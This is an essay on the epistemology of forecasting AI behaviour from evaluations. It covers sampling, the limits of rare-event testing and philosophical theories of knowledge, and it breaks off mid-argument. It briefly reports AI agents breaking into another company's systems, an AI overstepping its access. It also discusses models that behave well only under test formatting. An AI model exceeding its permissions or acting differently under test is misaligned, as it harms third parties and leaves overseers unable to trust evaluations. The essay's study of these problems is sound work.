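# Knowledge and reliable prediction of AI behaviour

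## What evaluators forecast about AI systems

People test AI systems largely to predict what they will do in ordinary use. An evaluator, meaning a person, team or institution that tests a system, gives it requests or tasks, records its responses, and uses them to forecast its behaviour in deployment, the period when it is in real use. For any such forecast, we can ask whether the evaluator knows it will come true or only has a good method of prediction that is sometimes wrong. Philosophers have long studied the first half of that question in the theory of knowledge. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, bears on what a fallible forecast is worth, and a smaller body of research deals with predictions that alter their own outcomes.

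How much any of this matters for AI depends on what evaluators try to forecast, which depends on how the systems produce their behaviour.

### How a language model produces a reply

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the next token is chosen. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, then selects a token, usually at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

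Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole reply:

P(reply | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

A request determines a probability distribution over complete replies, and the user sees one sample from it, so the same request sent twice can produce two different replies. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, explains that drawing a reply token by token samples exactly from this distribution. There are too many possible replies to list and check one by one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens.

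The operator can make unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn by changing a setting called temperature, which most language models use, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are roughly 99% and 1%, and at temperature 2 they are 75% and 25%. If a misbehaviour begins with an unlikely token, its frequency changes with the temperature, so an evaluator who tests at one temperature and forecasts for another is using the wrong distribution.

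At temperature zero the decoder always takes the most probable token, which removes only the randomness that designers intend. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from variation in the computing system itself, which persists at temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal trace some of that variation to the way a server groups requests into batches and to low-level numerical routines. A run repeats exactly if the model, the input, the decoder, the numerical environment and the state of the random-number generator are all fixed, but a customer of a commercial service seldom controls all of these.

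Agents are systems that use a language model to take actions such as searching a database or editing code. In an agent, a small difference in one random draw from the model can lead to larger differences later. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that receives the same message three times. On one run it asks a clarifying question, on another it checks the account first, and on a third it recommends passing the case to a human.

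### Who evaluates, and what waits on the result

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have set up in-house evaluations that run before and after release (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how to report flaws in AI systems, distinguishes such first-party evaluators from second parties, who work under contract to the developer, and third parties, who are independent of it.

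*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, with no view of the developer's internal systems. The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with the law and does not have to forecast anything about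 a model.

Governments have their own evaluators, but their position is insecure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. Its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

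The main decision that depends on evaluators' forecasts is whether to release a model, and with what restrictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. They give the example of several developers who added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

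*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators usually test an existing model. They work out how it could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, that triggers an action, such as withholding the model or halting its training until someone has dealt with the risk. If it cannot, developers conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to deploy. This conclusion about safety is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a stated action, in this case releasing the model. Barnett and Thiergart complain that it usually goes unstated.

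A weak point of these evaluations is that a model's failure at a task may only mean that the evaluators went about it the wrong way, whereas a success shows that the model can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test that greatly underestimated a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software vulnerability. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt.

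### Three forecasts from 3,000 tests

Suppose that an evaluator draws 3,000 requests at random from the use she expects a model to get, sends each of them once, and checks every reply for some misbehaviour B. Anything can serve as B so long as a checker can mark it present or absent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use successful instructions for making chlorine gas as one example. She finds no instance of B. Grant her, for the moment, that her checker makes no mistakes and that real requests will resemble her sample (the second of these is often false). She now makes three forecasts:

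- The next reply will not show B. This is a single-case forecast, about one occasion.
- B will occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. This is a rate forecast, about how often a behaviour occurs in a stated kind of use.
- B will never occur in ten million uses. This is a universal forecast, about every occasion in a stated deployment.

The evaluator has the same evidence for all three forecasts, but they differ enormously in strength. Across ten million uses, the rate forecast would still be true if B occurred 9,999 times, while a single occurrence would make the universal forecast false.

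A little arithmetic shows how far apart they can come. Jones and colleagues work with what they call the elicitation probability of a request, the probability that a reply drawn for that request shows the behaviour. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one instance of B is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose every request has an elicitation probability of one in ten million. The evaluator then has about a 0.03% chance of seeing B even once in 3,000 tests. Her single-case and rate forecasts are both almost sure to come true, the latter because she should expect about one instance of B in ten million uses and the forecast would be true even if there were thousands. But the chance that B occurs at least once in those ten million uses is about 63%, so her universal forecast is more likely false than true.

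The sizes in this example are realistic. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of requests, according to Jones and colleagues, while deployed language models process billions a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a paper on searching for rare behaviours, is motivated by the same concern that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. An evaluator who sends each request once also learns only whether the behaviour appeared in that one reply. Jones and colleagues sampled some requests repeatedly and found many with small but nonzero elicitation probabilities (below 1%, say), including requests that the model declined on most attempts. One would expect 3,000 replies without B from either a model that never shows B or one that shows it very rarely.

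### Accuracy and calibration

Evaluators' forecasts can differ in accuracy and in calibration. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. For yes-or-no forecasts, it is the share that come true, and for forecasts of a quantity, it depends on the size of the error. Calibration applies to forecasts that carry a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, when she gives a behaviour a 10% chance, it occurs in one case out of ten.

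A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and tell people almost nothing. For example, imagine that a model much worse than the one above shows B in 100 of 1,000 replies. Anna knows only this overall rate, so she gives every request a 10% chance of producing B. Ben reads the requests first. He gives 100 of them an 82% chance, and B appears in 82 of the replies. He gives the other 900 a 2% chance, and B appears in 18. Carla sorts the requests as Ben does but rounds her forecasts to 100% and 0%.

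| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated | Correct if read as yes or no | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% for every request | yes | 90.0% | 0.090 |
| Ben | 82% for 100 requests, 2% for 900 | yes | 96.4% | 0.032 |
| Carla | 100% for 100 requests, 0% for 900 | no | 96.4% | 0.036 |

The last column shows the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if B occurs, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the replies, so lower is better. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give a developer no information about which requests need a safeguard. Ben is just as well calibrated, and he identifies most of the replies where B occurs. Carla is as accurate as Ben on yes-or-no questions, but she is more certain than her record justifies.

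Anna's 90% accuracy is also somewhat misleading. Read as yes or no, her answer is always "no B", and the rarer the behaviour, the more often that answer is right. If a model shows B once in 2,000 replies, someone who always says "no B" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every instance.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also checked the direction of the errors, since an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. When they forecast the elicitation probability of the single riskiest request, their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method and the 50% expected of an unbiased one. These results are respectable, but the conditions were favourable because the "deployment" was a larger batch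 of machine-written requests from the same source as the test set.

### Knowing and reliably predicting

In ordinary speech, a person can know something only if it is true, but someone who predicts reliably can sometimes be wrong. If the evaluator says she knows that the next reply will not show B, and then it does, she only thought she knew. "She knew it wouldn't happen, but it did" sounds like a contradiction, or a loose way of saying that she felt sure. There is no contradiction in "She predicts these replies reliably, and she got this one wrong."

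Knowledge applies to individual claims, while reliability applies to the methods that produce them. Nobody can know a false claim, however careful they are. But a reliable forecast can turn out false, because it only has to come from a method that yields true forecasts in a high proportion of the relevant cases. A true forecast isn't necessarily knowledge either, since it may be a lucky guess. What else knowledge requires has long been disputed.

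Forecasts can be called reliable only if someone has counted how often they were right. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that evaluators could earn confidence in their forecasts of future models' abilities through a good track record, but that no such track records existed. A year later, Jones and colleagues published figures that began to provide one for a narrower task, forecasting the rare behaviour of models that already exist.

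Suppose that all three forecasts made by the evaluator with 3,000 clean replies will come true. Does she know any of them, or is she only predicting well? If she is only predicting, and so will sometimes be wrong, how many errors and of what kind can a developer tolerate before her forecasts are no use for deciding on a release? What happens to both answers once she can influence the system, either because the developer reads her forecast and changes the model or because she can adjust the model herself until it behaves as she predicted?

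## What a forecast needs in order to be knowledge

Suppose the evaluator with 3,000 clean replies forecasts that the next reply will not show B, and it doesn't. Whether she knew this in advance depends on what knowledge requires besides being right. Philosophers have proposed several conditions, and her forecast is a convenient test case for them because one reply is enough to show whether it was true.

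### Truth and belief

A forecast must be true to count as knowledge, and even this condition raises a difficulty. Aristotle discussed a sea battle that may or may not happen tomorrow. If the future is open, the claim that the battle will happen may be neither true nor false today, in which case there is nothing yet to know. A language model's next reply seems similar, since the decoder has not yet sampled its tokens.

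Those who accept knowledge of the future can answer that a forecast is true if the event happens, even if nothing today settles that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) separates truth from what anyone can establish, since a tossed coin may have landed heads even if nobody ever checks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* assumes that statements about the future are true or false, and notes that people ordinarily think they know a lot about the future, such as when the next election is. Someone who rejects that assumption can still wait for the model's reply and then ask whether the evaluator met the other conditions for knowledge when she made her forecast.

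She must also believe the forecast outright, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as closer to being sure than to being fairly confident. An evaluator who reports a 99.9% chance of a clean reply may not believe outright that the reply will be clean. She may know that B is improbable, but that could be true even if B appeared. Her forecast about the next reply can be knowledge only if she is prepared to say without qualification that it will not show B.

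### Three lucky evaluators

Suppose that in the original example the model shows B about once in ten million replies, and real requests resemble the tests. In each of the following three variants, the evaluator forecasts that the next reply will not show B, and she is right.

- Formatting quirk: Her testing software adds a numbered header to every request, and the model never shows B when it sees the header. Real requests have no header, and without it the model shows B in 30% of replies. The next reply happens to be one of the other 70%.
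- Lucky version: The developer has ten versions of the model. Nine of them show B often in real use but never when they see the header. The tenth never shows B at all. By chance the developer gives her the tenth to test, and then releases it.
- Blanket answer: The model shows B in one reply out of 1,000. She knows this figure, so she says "no B" of every reply without looking at the request, and she is right 99.9% of the time.

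### Justification and Gettier's cases

A traditional way to exclude lucky guesses is to define knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963) argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge.

Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that too. In his first case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but he does not know it.

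Bertrand Russell described a simpler case in 1948, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. An evaluator would be in the same position if her checker had crashed and was marking every reply clean, while the replies happened to be clean. In the formatting quirk case, the checker works and the fault lies in the requests, but the result is similar. She has a large sample and no reason to suspect the header, so she seems justified, but the next reply is clean only by luck.

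One proposed repair requires that the believer did not infer her belief from anything false. This explains why she lacks knowledge in the case of the formatting quirk, where she wrongly assumed that the model would treat real requests as it treated the tests. It doesn't explain why she lacks knowledge in the case of the lucky version, because that assumption is true of the tenth version. The lucky version resembles a case of Alvin Goldman's, in which Henry drives through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that he sees a barn. He has not reasoned from a falsehood, but most philosophers have been reluctant to say that he knows he sees a barn.

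Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that such repairs will keep failing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she gave a recipe for counterexamples. She starts with a false belief that is justified and meets whatever extra condition someone has proposed, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The recipe works against any added condition that a false belief could meet. The same argument applies to standards for testing AI systems, because if a false forecast can satisfy every item on a checklist, so can one that is true by accident.

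Whether the blanket answer is justified depends on the theory of justification. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, the philosopher Smith compares a probabilist theory with his own "normic" one. On the probabilist theory, a belief is justified if the evidence makes it probable enough, and 99.9% would usually be enough. On the normic theory, a belief is justified only if its being false would need more explanation than its being true. If everyone knows that a model shows B in one reply out of 1,000, an occasional instance of B needs no special explanation, so the high probability would not justify her belief.

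### Reliable methods

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. He noted that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

A forecast from tests is a piece of reasoning, and even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman therefore requires that the reasoning lead mostly to true conclusions when its premises are true, and that the premises themselves be justified. In the formatting quirk example, the evaluator's premises are that 3,000 replies were clean and that the model will treat real requests the same way. If she never considered the second premise, she may not be justified in believing it, and then her forecast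 is not justified either. She has a much better claim to be justified if she carefully compared her requests with real ones and the software added the header without her noticing.

Goldman also observes that inferences from random or varied samples produce less error than inferences from biased ones. Her sample was biased even though she drew the requests at random, because every request then acquired a feature that no real request has.

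Goldman offered this as a theory of justification, and he accepted that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge for other reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes the simplest version of the theory for knowledge: a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. Henry is a problem for this account because his eyesight is reliable, so he would count as knowing that he sees a barn. Similarly, if testing of this kind gives true forecasts for most models, the evaluator in the lucky version would count as knowing too.

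A reliabilist can answer by asking for reliability of two kinds. Global reliability covers all or many uses of a method, and local reliability covers situations closely linked to the one at hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both. Henry's eyesight is a poor guide to barns in that county, and the evaluator's tests are a poor guide to these ten versions, so neither of them knows. (How to decide which cases to count is a hard problem in its own right.)

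But the blanket answer passes both tests. The evaluator's method is right 99.9% of the time in this deployment, and it would be as accurate for any equally rare behaviour. A reliabilist who adds no further condition has to accept that, for 999 replies in 1,000, the evaluator knows the reply will be clean without having looked at anything about it.

### Sensitivity

A natural objection to the blanket answer is that she would have said "no B" whatever was coming. Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around this kind of objection. Nozick (1981) observed that the intermediate steps connecting a fact to someone's belief in it could all occur, and produce the belief, without the fact. He therefore required that the belief be sensitive, meaning that if it had been false, the person would not have held it by the same method.

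To apply the condition, philosophers consider possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. They look for the world most similar to ours in which the belief is false, and ask whether the person still holds it there. The evaluator who gives the blanket answer still holds the belief. So does the evaluator in the formatting quirk case, because her tests would have been clean even if the next reply had shown B.

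For the lucky version, the answer depends on how B would have come about. If the developer had given her another version, its tests would have been clean, and she would have made the same forecast and been wrong. If the tenth version had shown B with or without the header, she would have seen B in the tests and changed her forecast. Saul Kripke similarly pointed out that whether Henry's belief is sensitive depends on whether anyone could have put a façade where the real barn stands.

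The evaluator in the original example also fails the sensitivity condition. The model shows B about once in ten million replies, so the most similar world in which her forecast is false is one where the decoder drew an unlikely series of tokens. Her 3,000 tests would have been just as clean there, and she would have made the same forecast. Her case illustrates a general objection reported in the Oxford Bibliographies entry on sensitivity, that the condition seems to rule out knowledge by induction. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and most forecasts from tests rely on it. The condition is easier to meet for a behaviour that a model shows either on nearly every request or on none, since a model that was going to show it next would almost certainly have shown it in testing.

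The most influential objection to sensitivity is that it allows a person to know something without being able to know what follows from it. Suppose the evaluator reads a reply and sees that it is an ordinary soup recipe. Her belief is sensitive, because she would have noticed if the reply had been something else, such as a bread recipe. If the reply is an ordinary soup recipe, then it is not a secret message that looks exactly like one. But if it had been such a message, she would still have believed that it wasn't, so that belief is not sensitive. On Nozick's condition, she would know that the reply is an ordinary soup recipe but could not know that it is not a disguised message. Nozick accepted consequences of this kind, but most philosophers have not.

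Some still defend the general idea. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* proposes that a true belief is knowledge if the person's reasons for it would not have held had the belief been false, and argues that this version avoids the problem about what follows from known facts. This does not obviously help the evaluator, because her reasons are the 3,000 clean replies, and she would have had them even if the next reply had shown B.

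### The safety of a belief

Most philosophers who want a condition of this kind now prefer safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Whether a belief is safe depends on what happens in situations much like the actual one. Someone who believes it is noon because of the stopped clock could easily have been wrong, since she might have looked at it a few minutes earlier or later.

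The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three versions of the safety condition on knowledge. Ernest Sosa allows no nearby case in which the person believes the claim falsely. Timothy Williamson also allows no error in similar cases, but he counts more cases as similar. On some of his formulations, a nearby mistake about a different claim, made by the same method, is enough to keep the belief from being knowledge. Duncan Pritchard is more lenient. He starts from an account of luck on which someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone it misses by a metre. He therefore requires the belief to be true in all the closest cases, but only in most of those a little further away.

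These differences matter to an evaluator who uses the same 3,000 replies to forecast fifty kinds of misbehaviour. On Williamson's stricter versions, if she could easily have been wrong about one kind, that counts against her knowing the other 49 forecasts, even if those are correct. Sosa's version applies to each forecast separately.

In the formatting quirk case, her forecast could easily have been false, since nearly a third of replies in real use show B. In the lucky version it could also easily have been false, because the developer might have given her any of the other nine versions. This holds even though the released model will never show B, so every single-case forecast she makes about it will come true. Her luck would have been harmless if the other nine versions had shown B with or without the header, because her tests would then have exposed any of them and she would not have made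 the false forecast.

It can be hard to tell whether a belief is safe in this sense, because "easily" is vague. Williamson accepts that one may have to decide whether a person knows before one can decide which cases are similar enough to count. This limits the condition's use as an independent check on forecasts. Juan Comesaña also argues that knowledge does not require safety. In his example, Judy gives party guests correct directions but has orders to redirect a man called Michael. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. If he had, she would have misled him. Comesaña thinks that the guest still knows where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong.

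The table shows how the four forecasts fare.

| Condition | Original example | Formatting quirk | Lucky version | Blanket answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | met | met, if she chose her requests with care | met | met only if high probability is enough |
| Global reliability | met | met | met | met |
| Local reliability | met | not met | not met | met |
| Sensitivity | not met | not met | depends on how B would have come about | not met |
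| Safety of the belief | met, unless one unlikely draw counts as close | not met | not met | disputed |

### Vandenburgh's argument

The blanket answer is the awkward case, because it combines an excellent record with a doubtful claim to knowledge. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that many accurate algorithms leave their users in a similar position. His argument has four premises:

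1. To trust an algorithm is to treat its output as sufficient for belief.
2. One should believe something only if one is in a position to know it.
3. To know something, one must be right for the right reason, so that one's belief could not easily have been false.
4. An algorithm can be right in a high proportion of cases because of features that have no proper connection with the truth, so that even its correct outputs could easily have been wrong.

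He concludes from the third and fourth premises that a reliable algorithm can fail to give knowledge. He then adds the first two premises to conclude that people should not trust such an algorithm. The claim about knowledge does not depend on the claim about trust, so someone can accept the claim about knowledge while denying that belief or action requires knowledge.

Vandenburgh's main example comes from research by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, using images of healthy and infected patients from different collections. The model does very well in testing, partly because it has learned to tell the collections apart by irrelevant details, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. When DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with background details from infected patients' images, the model did worse. Vandenburgh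 argues that even if such a model were accurate in practice, its correct diagnoses would depend partly on how the patient happened to stand.

He compares this with a standard case about statistical evidence. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Someone who blames Blue Bus every time this happens will usually be right. But most people think this evidence isn't enough for a court to hold the company liable, or for anyone to know that the bus was theirs. The 80% figure describes the city's buses in general and has no direct connection with this crash. Similarly, Vandenburgh observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely diagnoses it will be right most of the time, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill.

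The disease example closely resembles the blanket answer, but his account of which possibilities count as close may not support the same verdict. He suggests that a possibility is close if its probability is above some threshold. The chance that another company's bus caused the crash is 20%, which is plausibly above the threshold. The chance that the next reply shows B is only 0.1%. If that is below the threshold, the blanket answer is safe in his sense, and he would need another reason to deny that the evaluator knows.

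### From a model's outputs to forecasts about a model

Vandenburgh writes about users who rely on a model's output to learn about something else, such as a patient's lungs. Applying his argument to forecasts about a model extends it, because in an evaluation the tests are the instrument and the model is what people want to know about. The argument carries over only if the tests can fail in the ways that his algorithms fail.

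The header in the formatting quirk is clearly like the space above the shoulders in some ways. It goes with good results in testing but has no connection with them in use. Evaluators can also use DeGrave and colleagues' method to look for the fault, by removing the header and running the requests again. The header matters only if removing it changes how often B appears. Vandenburgh gives a mathematical example in which a model has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It computes x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant number that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5. The model uses y in its calculation, but its answer is always right. Likewise, a header that changed the wording of a model's refusals, but not whether it refused, would not harm a forecast about B.

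His point about changes of setting also applies to forecasts of AI behaviour. He imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It works well where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even its correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong. He adds that knowledge requires protection only against tricks that are likely enough to occur where people use the system. This standard is demanding for a public language model if some users will try to make it misbehave. An evaluator who tested only ordinary requests may know what the model will do for an ordinary user without knowing what it will do for the next user, who may not be ordinary.

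The step is harder where the argument relies on the Blue Bus case. That case seems to lack evidence connected with the particular crash, such as an eyewitness report. But the next reply can't have produced any evidence, because it has not happened yet. If knowledge required evidence that the particular event had helped to produce, nobody could know anything about the future. A defender of the argument needs a looser connection, and a common cause is the obvious candidate. The model's training gave it certain tendencies, which produced the 3,000 clean replies and will also produce the next one.

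However, this looser connection may be too easy to satisfy, because the figure of one in 1,000 in the blanket answer also comes from the tendencies of the same model. The two evaluators' evidence is also more similar than it first appears. If the true rate of B were one in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of 3,000 clean replies in a row, so the tests in the original example don't entirely rule out the rate that the other evaluator assumes.

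Smith's normic theory offers one way to distinguish the evaluators. If a model that its developer trained to avoid B showed B after 3,000 clean replies, this would call for an explanation, and engineers would look for what triggered it. When a model is known to show B in one reply out of 1,000, people expect another instance from time to time. But if the only explanation in the first case were that the decoder had drawn an unlikely token, the evaluators would differ only in degree. Vandenburgh's argument therefore works well against forecasts from unrepresentative tests, but its implications for good tests of a behaviour that occurs at random are less clear.

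### The reliabilist's reply

Reliabilists can say that the X-ray case is no problem for their theory. Vandenburgh acknowledges that those who apply it to computers already insist that a model must be reliable where people use it. They add that good test results may not show this, so they ask for further evidence, such as a history of successful use. If the X-ray model fails in a new hospital, it was not reliable there. But they see nothing wrong with a diagnosis that depends partly on the space above the shoulders, as long as the model keeps working in every hospital that uses it.

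This reply works well for two of the variants. In the formatting quirk, the forecast "no B" is right for only 70% of real replies, and in the lucky version the tests mislead for nine versions out of ten. A reliabilist who requires local reliability can reject both forecasts without appealing to the safety of a belief. The reliabilist's advice is also easier for a developer to follow, because people can count errors in deployment but have to judge which possibilities are close.

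The reply does not solve the problem of the blanket answer. Reliabilists could accept that the evaluator knows, and attribute any reluctance to agree to her lack of effort. They could instead require a method whose answers vary with the facts, but that brings back something like sensitivity. The choice matters if someone has to identify which replies are safe to send unchecked, but it hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know how often B will occur, since the figure of one in 1,000 is all she needs.

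### Knowledge without certainty

Another reply is that the whole discussion asks too much of evaluators. Fallibilists hold that a person can know something on evidence that does not guarantee it. Most of the theories described above are fallibilist. Goldman does not require perfect reliability, and philosophers who require beliefs to be safe disregard remote possibilities of error.

Fallibilists have a strong argument from ordinary examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two. People readily say they know that sixty golfers won't all score a hole-in-one on a short hole, and that a monkey at a computer won't type out *War and Peace*, although neither event is impossible. If the world is not deterministic and any chance of error ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything about the future. So a one-in-ten-million chance of B doesn't show that the evaluator in the original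 example lacks knowledge. Williamson adds that a case may count as distant because something in it goes against an established trend, even if no law of nature forbids it. A run of 3,000 clean replies might be such a trend.

None of this helps the evaluator in the formatting quirk case or in the lucky version. The objection there was that the evaluator's forecasts were right by luck, not that the evaluator couldn't be certain of them.

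Fallibilism also faces a problem when forecasts are combined. Suppose the evaluator makes a separate forecast of "no B" for each of ten million replies, and all of them come true. If a one-in-ten-million chance of error is compatible with knowledge, she may have known each of them. Together they amount to her universal forecast, which had only about a 37% chance of being true. On Williamson's view, she can know the universal forecast if she bases it on knowing each single one, so she could have known something that was probably false. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio examined the alternative, on which a high chance of error does exclude knowledge. She would then know each of the ten million forecasts but could not know that they were all true. Anyone who finds both results hard to accept has a reason to doubt that she knew the single-case forecasts.

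## Knowing what a random process will do

When a decoder samples replies at random, even someone who knew everything about the model could not be certain what it will produce next, but they could know how probable each possible reply is. The evaluator's 3,000 clean replies are good evidence about some of these probabilities and almost no evidence about others, which affects her three forecasts very differently.

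### What 3,000 clean replies rule out

Suppose the model shows B at an unknown rate p. If the replies are independent of one another, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which 3,000 clean replies would have had only a 5% chance, the evaluator solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

and gets p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after n clean trials, 3/n is roughly a 95% upper bound on the rate. (The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) If the true rate were above the bound, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. That is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on how plausible low rates were before she tested anything.

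Doctors have the same difficulty with complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

The evaluator's forecast of a rate below 1 in 1,000 is therefore at the edge of what her tests support. They would support a weaker claim much better. If the true rate were 1 in 500, the chance of 3,000 clean replies would be about 0.25%, and if it were 1 in 100, less than one in ten trillion.

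Even a rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 instances of B in ten million uses, so the tests fall far short of supporting "never". They hardly distinguish a model that never shows B from one that shows it on average once in ten million replies, which has a 63% chance of showing it at least once in ten million uses. To reduce the chance of any B in ten million uses to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 195 million. By the rule of three, she would need nearly 600 million clean tests to support that rate, almost 60 times the number of expected uses.

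*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the requests are. The paper points out that the rate depends on what the evaluator counts. A checker that also flags borderline replies may find enough of them to measure, but the evaluator would then have to work out how often a borderline reply goes with a real instance of B.

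These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. If her 3,000 requests had been 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, and the rewordings of a question always gave the same result, she would have run only 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%. Dependence also matters after release. If instances of B come in bursts of ten, perhaps because users copy a request that worked, the same average rate of one in ten million gives only about a 10% chance of any B in ten million uses. However, a burst does more harm than a single instance.

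### From "this reply" to "never"

Many philosophers accept multi-premise closure, the principle that someone who knows several things and correctly deduces a conclusion from them also knows the conclusion. The step from knowing of each of ten million replies that it will be clean to knowing that all of them will be clean depends on this principle.

Deducing a conclusion from a single premise adds no risk of error, because the conclusion is true whenever the premise is, but when there are ten million premises, the risks of error in all of them accumulate.

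Henry Kyburg described a version of the problem, the lottery paradox, in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If that makes it rational to accept that a particular ticket will lose, it is rational to accept the same of every ticket, and therefore that no ticket will win. But everyone knows that one will. Knowledge has to be true, so nobody could know that the winning ticket will lose. This doesn't help much, because someone who knew that each of the other 999,999 tickets would lose could deduce which one would win.

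David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) raises a similar problem without a lottery. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. In the preface she writes that the book is bound to contain mistakes, as her earlier books did. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Similarly, if an evaluator signs a document containing 50 independent forecasts, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

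The evaluator's ten million forecasts about replies are more like the book than the lottery, because nothing guarantees that B will occur, so the forecasts may all be true. If she still shouldn't claim to know that B will never occur, she must either give up multi-premise closure or admit that she didn't know the individual forecasts. The second option may commit her to knowing very little about the future, even though it sounds cautious.

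### A thousand coins

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne (2014), in *Knowing Against the Odds*, imagine 1,000 fair coins in a row. Someone flips them in order and stops as soon as one lands heads. A spectator knows these rules. In fact the second coin will land heads, but she doesn't know that. Before the flipping starts, each of these claims about her seems true:

1. She knows that the flipper won't reach coin 1,000.
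2. For each coin after the first, if she knows that the flipper won't reach it, she knows that the coin before it won't land tails.
3. For each coin, if she knows that it won't land tails, she knows that the flipper won't reach it.
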